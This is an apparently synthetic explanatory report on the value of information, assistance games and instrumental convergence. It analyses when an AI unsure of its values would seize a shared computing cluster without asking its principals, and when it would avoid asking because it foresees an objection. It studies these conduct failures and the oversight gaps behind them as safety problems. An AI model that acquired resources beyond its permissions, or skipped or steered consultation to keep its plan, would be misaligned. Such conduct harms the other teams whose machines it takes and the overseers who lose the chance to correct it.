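# When Uncertainty About Values Gives an AI No Reason to Ask Before Acquiring Power

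## What a question is worth to an agent unsure of its values

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns an answer before acting than if it acts at once. Some AI researchers have based a safety proposal on this idea. They argue that a machine that is unsure what people value should have a reason to ask them before it does anything drastic. But it has no such reason when no answer could change what it does. Several writers on AI risk hold that power and resources are useful under almost any set of values. If they are right, a machine could be deeply unsure of its values and still have no reason to ask before acquiring power.

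Suppose an AI system is running a research project for a laboratory and finds that it could take over a large computing cluster that other teams use. It does not know exactly what its principals (the people it acts for) care about. It can take the cluster, carry on with the machines it has, or ask first.

Decision theory describes such an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Where an action could lead to several outcomes, the agent multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action for which it is highest. An agent unsure of its values has a further layer of uncertainty. It holds several value hypotheses, candidate utility functions any of which may be the right one, and gives each a probability. To rate an action it works out the expected utility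 under every value hypothesis and then averages those figures by probability. (This takes for granted that the candidate functions share a scale, so that ten points under one count for as much as ten under another.)

For the cluster, the AI's view might look like this. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the principals may care about most | Probability | Take the cluster | Carry on without it |
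|---|---|---|---|
| Fast results | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| Thoroughly checked results | 0.3 | 90 | 50 |
| People staying in charge of the machines | 0.2 | −50 | 60 |

Taking the cluster has an expected utility of 50 + 27 − 10 = 67, compared with 57 for carrying on. An AI that could not ask would take the cluster, even though it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this is badly wrong.

### The formula

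Now let the AI ask, and let the answer settle for certain which value hypothesis is right. The worth of that answer is the value of perfect information:

E[max over a of U(a)] − max over a of E[U(a)]

Here a is an action, U(a) is its utility under whichever value hypothesis is right, and E is the average over the value hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the agent learns which hypothesis is right and then picks the best action for it. The average comes last because the agent does not yet know what it will learn. In the second term, the agent must pick one action for all the hypotheses, so the average comes first.

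In the example, the first term is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 89. The last value is 60 because an AI that knew its principals wanted to stay in charge would leave the cluster alone. The second term is 67, so the answer is worth 22 points, and the AI should ask if the delay and the use of its principals' time would lose fewer points than that. All 22 points come from the last row of the table, which contains a dissenting hypothesis, one under which acquiring power is worse than not acquiring it. Power here means the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about.

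Suppose instead that the AI had never considered that row, and gave its probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the principals want many research questions covered. Under that hypothesis, taking the cluster has a utility of 80 and carrying on has a utility of 40. Taking the cluster is then best in every row, so both terms of the formula come to 93 and the answer is worth nothing, even though the AI is as unsure as before, with the same three probabilities.

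Real answers are seldom perfect. A hurried deputy might reply for the principals, and might object to the plan with probability 0.8 if they do want to stay in charge and with probability 0.1 if they do not. The agent then updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly that hypothesis predicted the answer. An objection lifts the dissenting hypothesis from 0.2 to about 0.67, and the AI leaves the cluster alone; without an objection it falls to about 0.05, and the AI goes ahead. For answers of this sort the general formula is

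E over answers y of (max over a of E[U(a) given y]) − max over a of E[U(a)]

which in this case gives 81.4 − 67 = 14.4. The deputy's unreliable word is worth about two thirds of the truth.

This report measures a question's worth by the increase in expected utility that its answer brings, a measure that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961. Among the alternatives it compares is the most that an agent should pay for the answer, which it traces to Ronald Howard in 1967. Also in 1967, I. J. Good proved that, under standard assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched this result in a manuscript in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper as another forerunner.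 Skyrms also gives the two cases in which the gain is zero: every possible result would lead to the same act, or the agent is already certain what the result will be.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask. In the table above, a question that told the AI only whether its principals prefer speed to thoroughness would resolve much of its uncertainty, but would be worthless because taking the cluster comes out ahead on either answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make the same criticism of assistants that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Their system, built on a language model, generates several interpretations of what the user may mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected benefit of asking, minus the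 burden on the user, exceeds that of acting now. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, it often calculated that asking first added nothing. That result would not apply to the cluster if the other teams could not get it back.

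### Assistance games

The hope that uncertainty would make machines ask comes largely from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. People seldom manage to write down everything they care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that a capable enough machine with a fixed objective will take steps to ensure it succeeds, "including acquiring physical and computational resource", and will defend itself against interference. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

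Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a model that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in a shared world, and both receive the same reward after every step. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, which it updates as it watches what the human does. Because they share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designers need not add either as a separate goal.

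Under its assumptions, the set-up leads to several kinds of deference. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists several, including that the robot will avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know and will never have a positive incentive to stop a human from switching it off. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, discourages clarifying questions because it rewards a good single reply. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes this point, and trains an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without telling it what they are building.

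The paper that introduced the game also gives an example in which the robot eventually has no reason to ask. The human and the robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the robot thinks all values of θ are equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50. If it could learn θ before choosing, its expected reward would be about 68, so knowing θ is worth about 18.

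Now the human makes two staples. Under the strategy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider, she does this only when θ is below one third. The robot still does not know θ, but for every value that remains possible, 90 staples are worth more than 60, 50 of each are worth exactly 50, and 90 paperclips are worth less than 30. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, and nothing else the human could truthfully tell it about θ would change this choice.

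Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that expects to learn nothing more about its values should maximise the mean reward function, the probability-weighted average of all its value hypotheses, as if that average were a known goal. In the office-supplies case, it acts as though θ were one sixth. Russell accepts this, but distinguishes his machines from the standard model by their access to further evidence. Uncertainty cannot be reduced to an average while a machine can still learn more about what people want. The staples example suggests that the evidence must also be able to change the machine's choice. If it cannot, a robot that can consult its principals behaves the same as one with no way to ask them.

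### Instrumental convergence

Whether that condition holds for acquiring power depends on how far different values agree about power. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the two best-known arguments that they agree a great deal. Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is to acquire resources. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot doesn't value space, time, free energy or matter for their own sake, but having more of them would let it play more and better chess. They would also help with almost any other goal.

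*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual name. The thesis is that some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, better technology and resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using extra resources to check its count, as long as it has no better use for them and can acquire them without sacrificing anything it cares about. Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and that rivals of similar strength complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

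A footnote in the same paper contains the other half of the argument, which is that information has zero value to you if it will never affect any of your decisions. Bostrom does not combine the two halves. Doing so requires applying the thesis to a single agent. He compares many agents with different final goals and finds that the same means are useful to them. An agent unsure of its values has many candidate goals, and if all of them recommend the same means, it does not need to find out which goal is right before pursuing those means.

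*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference (2022)*, an essay that prints an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, imagines an AI convinced that it should fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it asks. People tell it red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The answer was useful to the AI, but every hypothesis it considered involved filling the universe with paperclips, and only the colour was in doubt. Russell objects that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given probability zero to every other account of what people want. Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops looking for evidence when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well short of certainty, and that any learning rule we now know how to write down would by then have settled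 far from true human values.

Russell's objection works well against the paperclip example, since hardly anybody would design a machine with such narrow beliefs. It has less force if instrumental convergence is true, because the agent's hypotheses about its values can then differ widely and still agree that it should acquire power. But they must agree completely, or nearly so, for the agent to have no reason to ask. Bostrom claims only that resources serve a wide range of goals, and the table above shows how much a single dissenting hypothesis with a probability of 0.2 can raise the value of asking.

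With the agreement stated at full strength, the argument runs:

1. A question has value to an agent only if some answer could change which action it takes.
2. Every value hypothesis that the agent considers plausible favours acquiring power.
3. So the question whether to acquire power is worth nothing to the agent, and it acquires power without asking.

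## When asking is worth nothing or almost nothing

The first step of this argument is a theorem with a short proof. Take an agent with a finite number of value hypotheses. Hypothesis i has a probability pᵢ above zero and gives action a the utility Uᵢ(a). Let a* be an action with the highest expected utility on what the agent knows now. The value of perfect information is then

Σᵢ pᵢ × [max over a of Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(a*)]

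which is the earlier formula with both terms under one sum. Each bracket is the agent's regret under one hypothesis: how far a* falls short of the best action if that hypothesis is right. A regret cannot be negative and every probability is positive, so the sum is zero only if every regret is zero. In that case a* is best, or tied for best, under every hypothesis. Conversely, if some action is best under every hypothesis, no other action can have a higher expected utility. The agent can take that action as a*, and every regret is zero. Perfect information is therefore worth exactly zero if and only if one action is best under every hypothesis with positive probability. Hypotheses that meet this condition are unanimous.

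The condition does not depend on the probabilities of the hypotheses or the scale of their utilities. An agent can shift its belief between hypotheses that share the same best action without gaining any reason to ask. Multiplying all the utilities under one hypothesis by a thousand also leaves the same action best, and comparisons of scale between hypotheses matter only when a different action is best under one of them.

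Unanimity also covers every question about the agent's values, not just the one that would settle everything. Whatever an agent would do after a partial or unreliable answer, it could do at least as well knowing the truth. If the truth is worth nothing, so is every answer that falls short of it, and so is any series of such answers. (Questions of plain fact are another matter. The AI may still want to know whether the cluster works.)

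The second step of the argument supports the conclusion only if every hypothesis favours the same acquisition, and "acquiring power" may not be a single action. Suppose the AI can take the cluster by stopping either the first team's jobs or the second team's. Its principals would welcome the extra machines, but they badly want one team's work left alone, and the AI thinks each team is equally likely to be the one. Stopping the right team's jobs is worth 10, stopping the wrong team's is worth −10, and carrying on without the cluster is worth 5. Both hypotheses favour taking the cluster, but each way of taking it has an expected utility of 0. An AI that could not ask would therefore leave the cluster alone, so asking is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

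### A formula for two actions

Now let the agent have just two actions, A (acquire) and N (do not), and write (x)+ for x if x is positive and 0 if it is not. Under any hypothesis, the better of the two utilities equals U_N + (U_A − U_N)+, because an informed agent gets at least U_N and, where A is better, the difference as well. It also equals U_A + (U_N − U_A)+. On average, then, knowing the truth beats always choosing N by E[(U_A − U_N)+] and beats always choosing A by E[(U_N − U_A)+]. An agent that cannot ask picks the action with the higher expected utility, which is the one that information improves on least. So

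value of perfect information = min(E[(U_A − U_N)+], E[(U_N − U_A)+])

For an agent inclined to acquire power, the second figure is smaller. It is the sum, over every hypothesis under which acquiring power is the wrong choice, of the hypothesis's probability times the loss from acquiring power if it is true.

Here is a fresh set of illustrative numbers for the cluster.

| Hypothesis | Take the cluster (A) | Carry on without it (N) | Gain from taking it |
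|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 |

No entry in the last column is negative, so E[(U_N − U_A)+] is zero and asking is worth nothing, whatever the three probabilities.

Suppose instead that taking the cluster is worth −40 under the third hypothesis, and that the probabilities are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Taking the cluster still has the higher expected utility, 8.24 against 4.4. But under the third hypothesis it is now 45 points worse than not taking it, so asking is worth 0.02 × 45 = 0.9. The AI asks if asking would lower utility by less than 0.9, and otherwise takes the cluster. That threshold is low, given that taking the cluster without asking has a one in fifty chance of losing 45 points, more than seven times the most the AI could gain by taking it.

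### Small doubts, delays and unreliable answers

Asking is worth little in this example because dissent is unlikely. It can be worth even less when dissent is likely but acting against it would lose little. If the third hypothesis had a probability of 0.30 and taking the cluster lost only half a point under it, asking would be worth 0.15 points.

Delay doesn't change the value of the answer, but it reduces the net value of asking. If each day of waiting takes 0.3 points off the project's value, the AI will consult a principal who replies within two days but not one who takes four, unless it can act first and ask afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalty for asking. Lowering it would make their assistant ask more often, but only where the answer has some value. If the same action is best under every hypothesis, the AI is indifferent between asking and going ahead,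 even with no penalty for asking.

An unreliable answer is worth nothing if it can't change the AI's plan. Suppose a principal either approves or objects, and the reply is equally likely to be right whichever hypothesis is true. An objection raises the probability of the dissenting hypothesis, but the AI changes its plan only if that probability passes about 9.7 per cent, where taking the cluster and carrying on have the same expected utility.

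| How often the reply is right | Probability of the dissenting hypothesis after an objection | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0 |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 15.5% | 0.34 |
| 95% | 27.9% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

Asking is worth nothing to this AI unless the principal's replies are right more than about 84 per cent of the time. Asking a principal who is right four times out of five is therefore worth no more than tossing a coin. Above the threshold, the value of asking rises steadily to 0.9.

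The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the general pattern in 1984, which Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, summarise as the marginal value of a small amount of information being zero. On the usual assumptions, free information never hurts, so useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the geometric reason. When an agent has finitely many actions worth considering, each is best over a whole region of possible beliefs. If the agent's belief lies inside a region, information that shifts it too little to cross into another is worthless. The AI in the example starts at 2 per cent and the border is at 9.7 per cent, so information that cannot move its belief that far has no value to it.

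Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states and signals. Chade and Schlee's later paper, *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, gives conditions for the same result in a more general setting. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information alone, which applies whatever the decision maker wants.

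Whether a small amount of information is worth anything depends partly on how one measures the amount, as Radner and Stiglitz noted. Whitmeyer measures it by how far an answer moves the agent's beliefs on average, and assumes the agent gets the most useful answer of any given size. On this measure even the smallest amount has positive worth, as long as the agent has a real choice to make, because a small amount of information can be a small chance of learning a great deal. In the cluster example, asking a principal who tells the AI the whole truth one time in a hundred, and otherwise says nothing, is worth 0.009. That is little, but more than asking the principal who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth. If the agent instead gets the least useful answer of each size, Whitmeyer proves that small amounts are worthless from almost any starting belief. An AI that can choose its questions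 should therefore prefer those with a chance of a decisive reply to those that always bring a vague one.

The AI may also do better to ask two principals. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently. One objection raises the probability of the dissenting hypothesis to only 7.5 per cent, so the AI would ignore it. Two objections raise it to about 25 per cent, and the AI leaves the cluster alone. Together the two replies are worth 0.39, but each alone is worth nothing, so an AI that evaluates each question separately will never ask the first. The AI needs to ask the second principal only if the first objects, which happens about a fifth of the time.

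### Choosing questions by their worth

Researchers in preference elicitation, the study of how software should learn what its users want, adopted the value of information to spare people needless questions. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. The tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the information. Its decision model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many for a patient to rate one by one.

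Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from those of 51 pregnant women. It uses this distribution to find the best strategy for a new patient, then asks her the question with the highest value of information. Each question offers a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. After each answer, the program updates the distribution and repeats these steps. It stops when the patient's expected loss from following the current recommendation falls below a set threshold. That loss is the average regret in the formula above, so the program stops when perfect information would be worth less than the threshold.

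Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on women whose answers they had left out of the estimate. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest loss was 0.28. With the stricter threshold, the program asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the largest loss fell to 0.087. Stopping once the average loss is small can still serve an unusual patient badly, much as the AI could still lose 45 despite its figure of 0.9.

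Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, accepts that a question is worth asking if its value exceeds the burden of asking it, but objects to valuing questions one at a time. In Boutilier's example, a user loves two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, and cares little for the other four. The program doesn't know which pair the user loves, and can choose either a gamble between any two neighbours or a safe seventh outcome worth between 0.7 and 0.8. A single question can narrow the possibilities to two pairs at best. The best gamble is then worth about 0.725 on average, slightly less than the safe outcome, so no single answer changes the decision. A program that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and recommends the safe outcome, even though a planned series of questions could identify the pair and let it choose a gamble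 worth about 0.95.

Boutilier treats the whole conversation as one planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the program cannot observe the user's utility function but can gather evidence about it before deciding. This takes a lot of computation, and in Boutilier's own trials approximation errors sometimes led the program to ask nonsensical questions or repeat itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant instead evaluates each question on the assumption that it will act as soon as it has the answer, so it could miss a worthwhile series of questions, as the simpler program does.

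Robots in assistance games, which learn and act at the same time, also ask only what bears on their plans. A robot tidying a kitchen doesn't need to know how its owner would like the garden planted. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, count this as an advantage over reward learning, which treats finding out what the human wants as a separate task. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for the same feature in its own method, in which the assistant reduces its uncertainty about a user where this matters for its decisions.

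An AI would skip the question about power for the same reason it skips the question about the garden. If all its hypotheses favour taking the cluster, no answer to "May I take it?" would change its plan. Giving the AI a better method for choosing questions would not help, since even a perfect method would leave this one out.

The two questions differ in where the hypotheses come from. Chajewska and colleagues estimated theirs from real patients, and the initial distribution was broad, so the program usually overestimated the patient's loss and did not stop too soon. An AI whose hypotheses leave out people who mind losing control of their machines would underestimate the loss, and might put it at zero. It would then drop the question about power from its list along with the trivial ones. Its principals could not tell from its silence whether the question was trivial or the AI had never considered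 the hypothesis that made it important.

### When free information can do harm

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, assumes that an answer reveals something already settled. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents for which this is false, because the answer itself determines what they will value. In their example, a child adopts whichever career goal a parent names first, banker or doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards one goal in this way, and uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot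 change.

In one experiment, simulated agents learned to act on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker". It still asked her before collecting the money, because its goal became "banker" only once she had said so. This gave it a total reward of 9.5, when going straight to the money would have given it 9.9. An ordinary learner would put no value on an answer it could already predict.

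In another version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this too, but it asked neither. Until it asked, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it went for the money and gave itself a score of 4.9. Under the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

An AI that learned its values this way could avoid asking about the cluster even though one of its hypotheses counts against acquiring it. If it foresaw an objection, it would keep quiet, because it expects 8.24 by its present mixture of values and could get only 5 once the objection had made the third hypothesis its goal. Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to what people would have said had the agent not influenced them. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone would have written down if nobody had switched it on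 gains nothing by avoiding or steering the conversation. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Many designers would want to be able to correct a machine's goals as it works, and that ability carries this risk.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that no agent should be certain of this, since people make well-known errors of reasoning and any physical system, including an AI, can malfunction. This doubt can make it rational to refuse free and relevant information. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. Seeing the first toss would help her choose a modest bet with an expected gain of one third. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she would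 read too much into it and choose a reckless bet with an expected loss of 2. For her, the expected value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than one seventh. It is then rational for her not to look, even if she would in fact have reasoned perfectly well.

Another of Neth's examples is closer to the case of unanimous hypotheses. Ann knows that the coin is fair, so the first toss gives her no information about the second. If she reasons correctly, she will decline to bet however the first toss lands, so looking at it is worth exactly zero. If there is a probability ε that she would fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that heads makes tails more likely next time, looking is worth −ε/2. Similarly, an AI with unanimous hypotheses is indifferent to a free question about whether to take the cluster if it is certain that it will interpret the reply correctly. If it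 thinks there is any chance that a reply would mislead it into giving up the plan it now considers best, it has a reason not to ask.

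## Gains in power that every utility function favours

Asking can be worthwhile if even one hypothesis about the AI's values disfavours a gain in power, so the second step of the argument requires a stronger claim than Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a way to separate the gains in power that every utility function favours from those that only most favour. Tarsney aims to predict the behaviour of AI systems whose goals nobody knows, but several of his results also apply to a system that does not know its own goals.

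### Positions and the lotteries they offer

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Each strategy gives every final outcome some probability, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. Each position in the tree therefore offers a set of lotteries, one for each strategy available from there, plus all their mixtures, since the agent can also pick its strategy at random.

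An agent that maximises expected utility rates a position by the best lottery available from it. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. His four power relations each define "wider" precisely in a different way.

Suppose the AI's research project can end in a quick answer, a thoroughly checked answer or a broad survey of many questions. With its own machines, the AI can aim for any of these and get it with probability 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. With the cluster, those figures become 0.8 and 0.1. The numbers are again illustrative. All possible lotteries over three outcomes fill a triangle, with certainty of one outcome at each corner. The lotteries the AI has now form a small triangle in the middle, and those it would have with the cluster form a larger triangle around it.

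### Inclusion and interiority

The simplest power relation is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more. Interiority also requires the smaller set of lotteries to lie strictly inside the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. The cluster meets both conditions. If it improved only the AI's chances of a quick answer, it would satisfy inclusion but not interiority.

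To measure how widely agents favour power, Tarsney considers a random agent, whose utility function comes from a probability distribution. He makes only weak assumptions about this distribution: swapping the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely utility function, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost surely not indifferent between all outcomes. When two options tie, the agent picks at random.

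A power relation is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The larger set contains the best lottery in the smaller one, so it is at least as good under every utility function. In the triangle, a straight line can separate at least one extra lottery in the larger set from the whole of the smaller set. Some utility function increases across that line, so it assigns the extra lottery higher utility than anything in the smaller set. The same is true of slightly different utility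 functions, so a random agent has some chance of having one of them. Convergence is not absolute because, under other utility functions, the same lottery is best in both sets, and an agent with one of those is indifferent between the sets.

Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. The best lottery in the smaller set can be improved by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the larger set contains the improved lottery because it has room in every direction. This holds for every utility function that prefers at least one outcome to another. In the cluster example, the improvement is 0.3 times the amount by which the best outcome's utility exceeds the average utility of the three, which is positive unless all three are equally good.

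Both results are elementary, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that on some definitions the usefulness of power becomes a tautology. Tarsney replies that the results still cover several of the goals on the usual lists of instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only the lottery that follows from its doing nothing, and a surviving agent could roughly match that by doing nothing too. An agent that gathers free information can ignore it, so it loses no lottery either, which is closely related to Good's theorem. Tarsney finds the case of money, energy and computing power more tenuous, because supposing that they help with every possible end takes a good deal of idealisation.

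### What inclusion implies for asking

Suppose the AI's value hypotheses are any utility functions over the three results. Under each of them, the best lottery with the cluster is at least as good as the best lottery without it. Asking whether to take the cluster therefore has zero value, whatever probabilities the AI gives its hypotheses. This argument doesn't depend on any of Tarsney's assumptions about random agents, because it compares having the cluster with not having it under each utility function separately.

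Whether the AI expects to learn more later also makes no difference. With the cluster, it could still follow any plan that it could follow with its own machines, including a plan to ask people what they want and do it.

The AI still gains from asking which of the three results its principals want. If it thinks they are equally likely to want each one and doesn't ask, it has a one-in-three chance of delivering the right one, with or without the cluster. Once it knows which they want, its chance is 0.6 without the cluster and 0.8 with it. So the AI has good reason to ask what to do with the machines, but no reason to make taking them depend on the answer.

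### Relabelled sets

Few real choices satisfy inclusion, since most actions close off something that another action would have left open. Tarsney therefore tries a broader idea of power that does not depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. Under permuted inclusion, one position is more powerful than another if its set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other's set, in which some outcomes have swapped places, plus further lotteries. Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to lie strictly inside the larger set.

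Suppose the AI would have to give up its own machines in exchange for the cluster. Its own machines are set up for quick answers. They give a quick answer with probability 0.6, and a checked answer or a broad survey with probability 0.2 each. The cluster suits long jobs, so with it the AI could get a checked answer or a broad survey with probability 0.8, but a quick answer with probability 0.4 at most. If we swap "quick" and "checked" in the old machines' lottery, it falls strictly inside the set of lotteries available with the cluster, so the cluster gives more power in both permuted senses. But an AI whose principals want only a quick answer should keep its own machines.

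That hypothesis is enough to make asking useful. Suppose the three possible wishes are equally likely, and the AI will learn which is right after it has chosen its machines. Taking the cluster without asking then gives it an average chance of 0.67 of delivering the right result. Asking first raises this to 0.73.

Under Tarsney's Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. A random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, because every utility function has an equally likely counterpart with the same outcomes swapped. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make the agent less likely to prefer it, but need not make the agent more likely to. In Tarsney's counterexample, one position offers a single lottery, which gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3,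 1/6). Despite the extra lottery, an agent prefers the second position only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, which a random agent does half the time.

By Proposition 4, permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The proof starts with a utility function that gives the smaller set and its relabelled copy equal value. The larger set has a higher value than both because it surrounds the copy with a margin. If the utility function is shifted slightly towards the smaller set, the smaller set becomes more valuable than the copy, but the larger set remains more valuable than either. Such utility functions have positive probability, and they tip what would otherwise be an even split in favour of the larger set.

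| Power relation | A random agent's choice | Can a utility function favour the less powerful position? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | More likely to choose the more powerful position | No, though some are indifferent |
| Interiority | Chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 | No |
| Permuted inclusion | At least as likely to choose the more powerful position | Yes |
| Permuted interiority | More likely to choose the more powerful position | Yes |

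Inclusion and permuted interiority have the same degree of convergence. Under inclusion, though, the utility functions that don't favour the gain in power are indifferent to it, so they give an agent no reason to ask. Under permuted interiority they can oppose it, so an agent that holds one of them as a value hypothesis may have a reason to ask.

### Agents that want different kinds of power

No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Tarsney proves this in Proposition 5 with a choice between two kinds of power. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

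Suppose there are ten outcomes. An easy-to-please agent, which values nine of them at 1 and one at 0, gets 1 from the power to rule out and about 0.92 from the power to promote. A hard-to-please agent, which values one at 1 and nine at 0, gets about 0.11 from the power to rule out and 0.25 from the power to promote. Tarsney's three conditions don't determine which of these groups a random agent's utility function probably came from, so they don't determine which power the agent is likelier to choose.

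An AI that didn't know how demanding its principals were would face the same choice. If it thought the two cases equally likely, and expected to learn later which outcome to rule out or promote, it would choose the power to promote. Asking first would still be worth about 0.04, because some kind of power is useful under all its hypotheses, but the best kind depends on which hypothesis is true.

### Near-absolute power

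The gaps in the ranking matter less for positions of absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It makes every lottery available, including all those that any other position offers. Tarsney thinks nobody is likely to have it, but a position's attractiveness changes smoothly with the lotteries it offers, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that it will tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it.

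The same reasoning limits the value of asking. If an AI could bring about any outcome it chose with probability 0.99, it could copy any lottery available through its other options with at most a 1 per cent chance of failure. On a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, acquiring this power would reduce expected utility by at most 0.01 under any hypothesis about values, so the value of asking first would also be at most 0.01. Under these assumptions, the more complete the power, the less reason the AI has to ask before taking it.

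Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may do relatively little to help us predict what an AI will do in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything like absolute power.

### Whether it matters how the AI got there

The cluster example described the end of the project only by its result, which could be a quick answer, a checked answer or a broad survey. Utilities assigned to those results cannot express the hypothesis that first raised the problem, that the principals care about people staying in charge of the machines.

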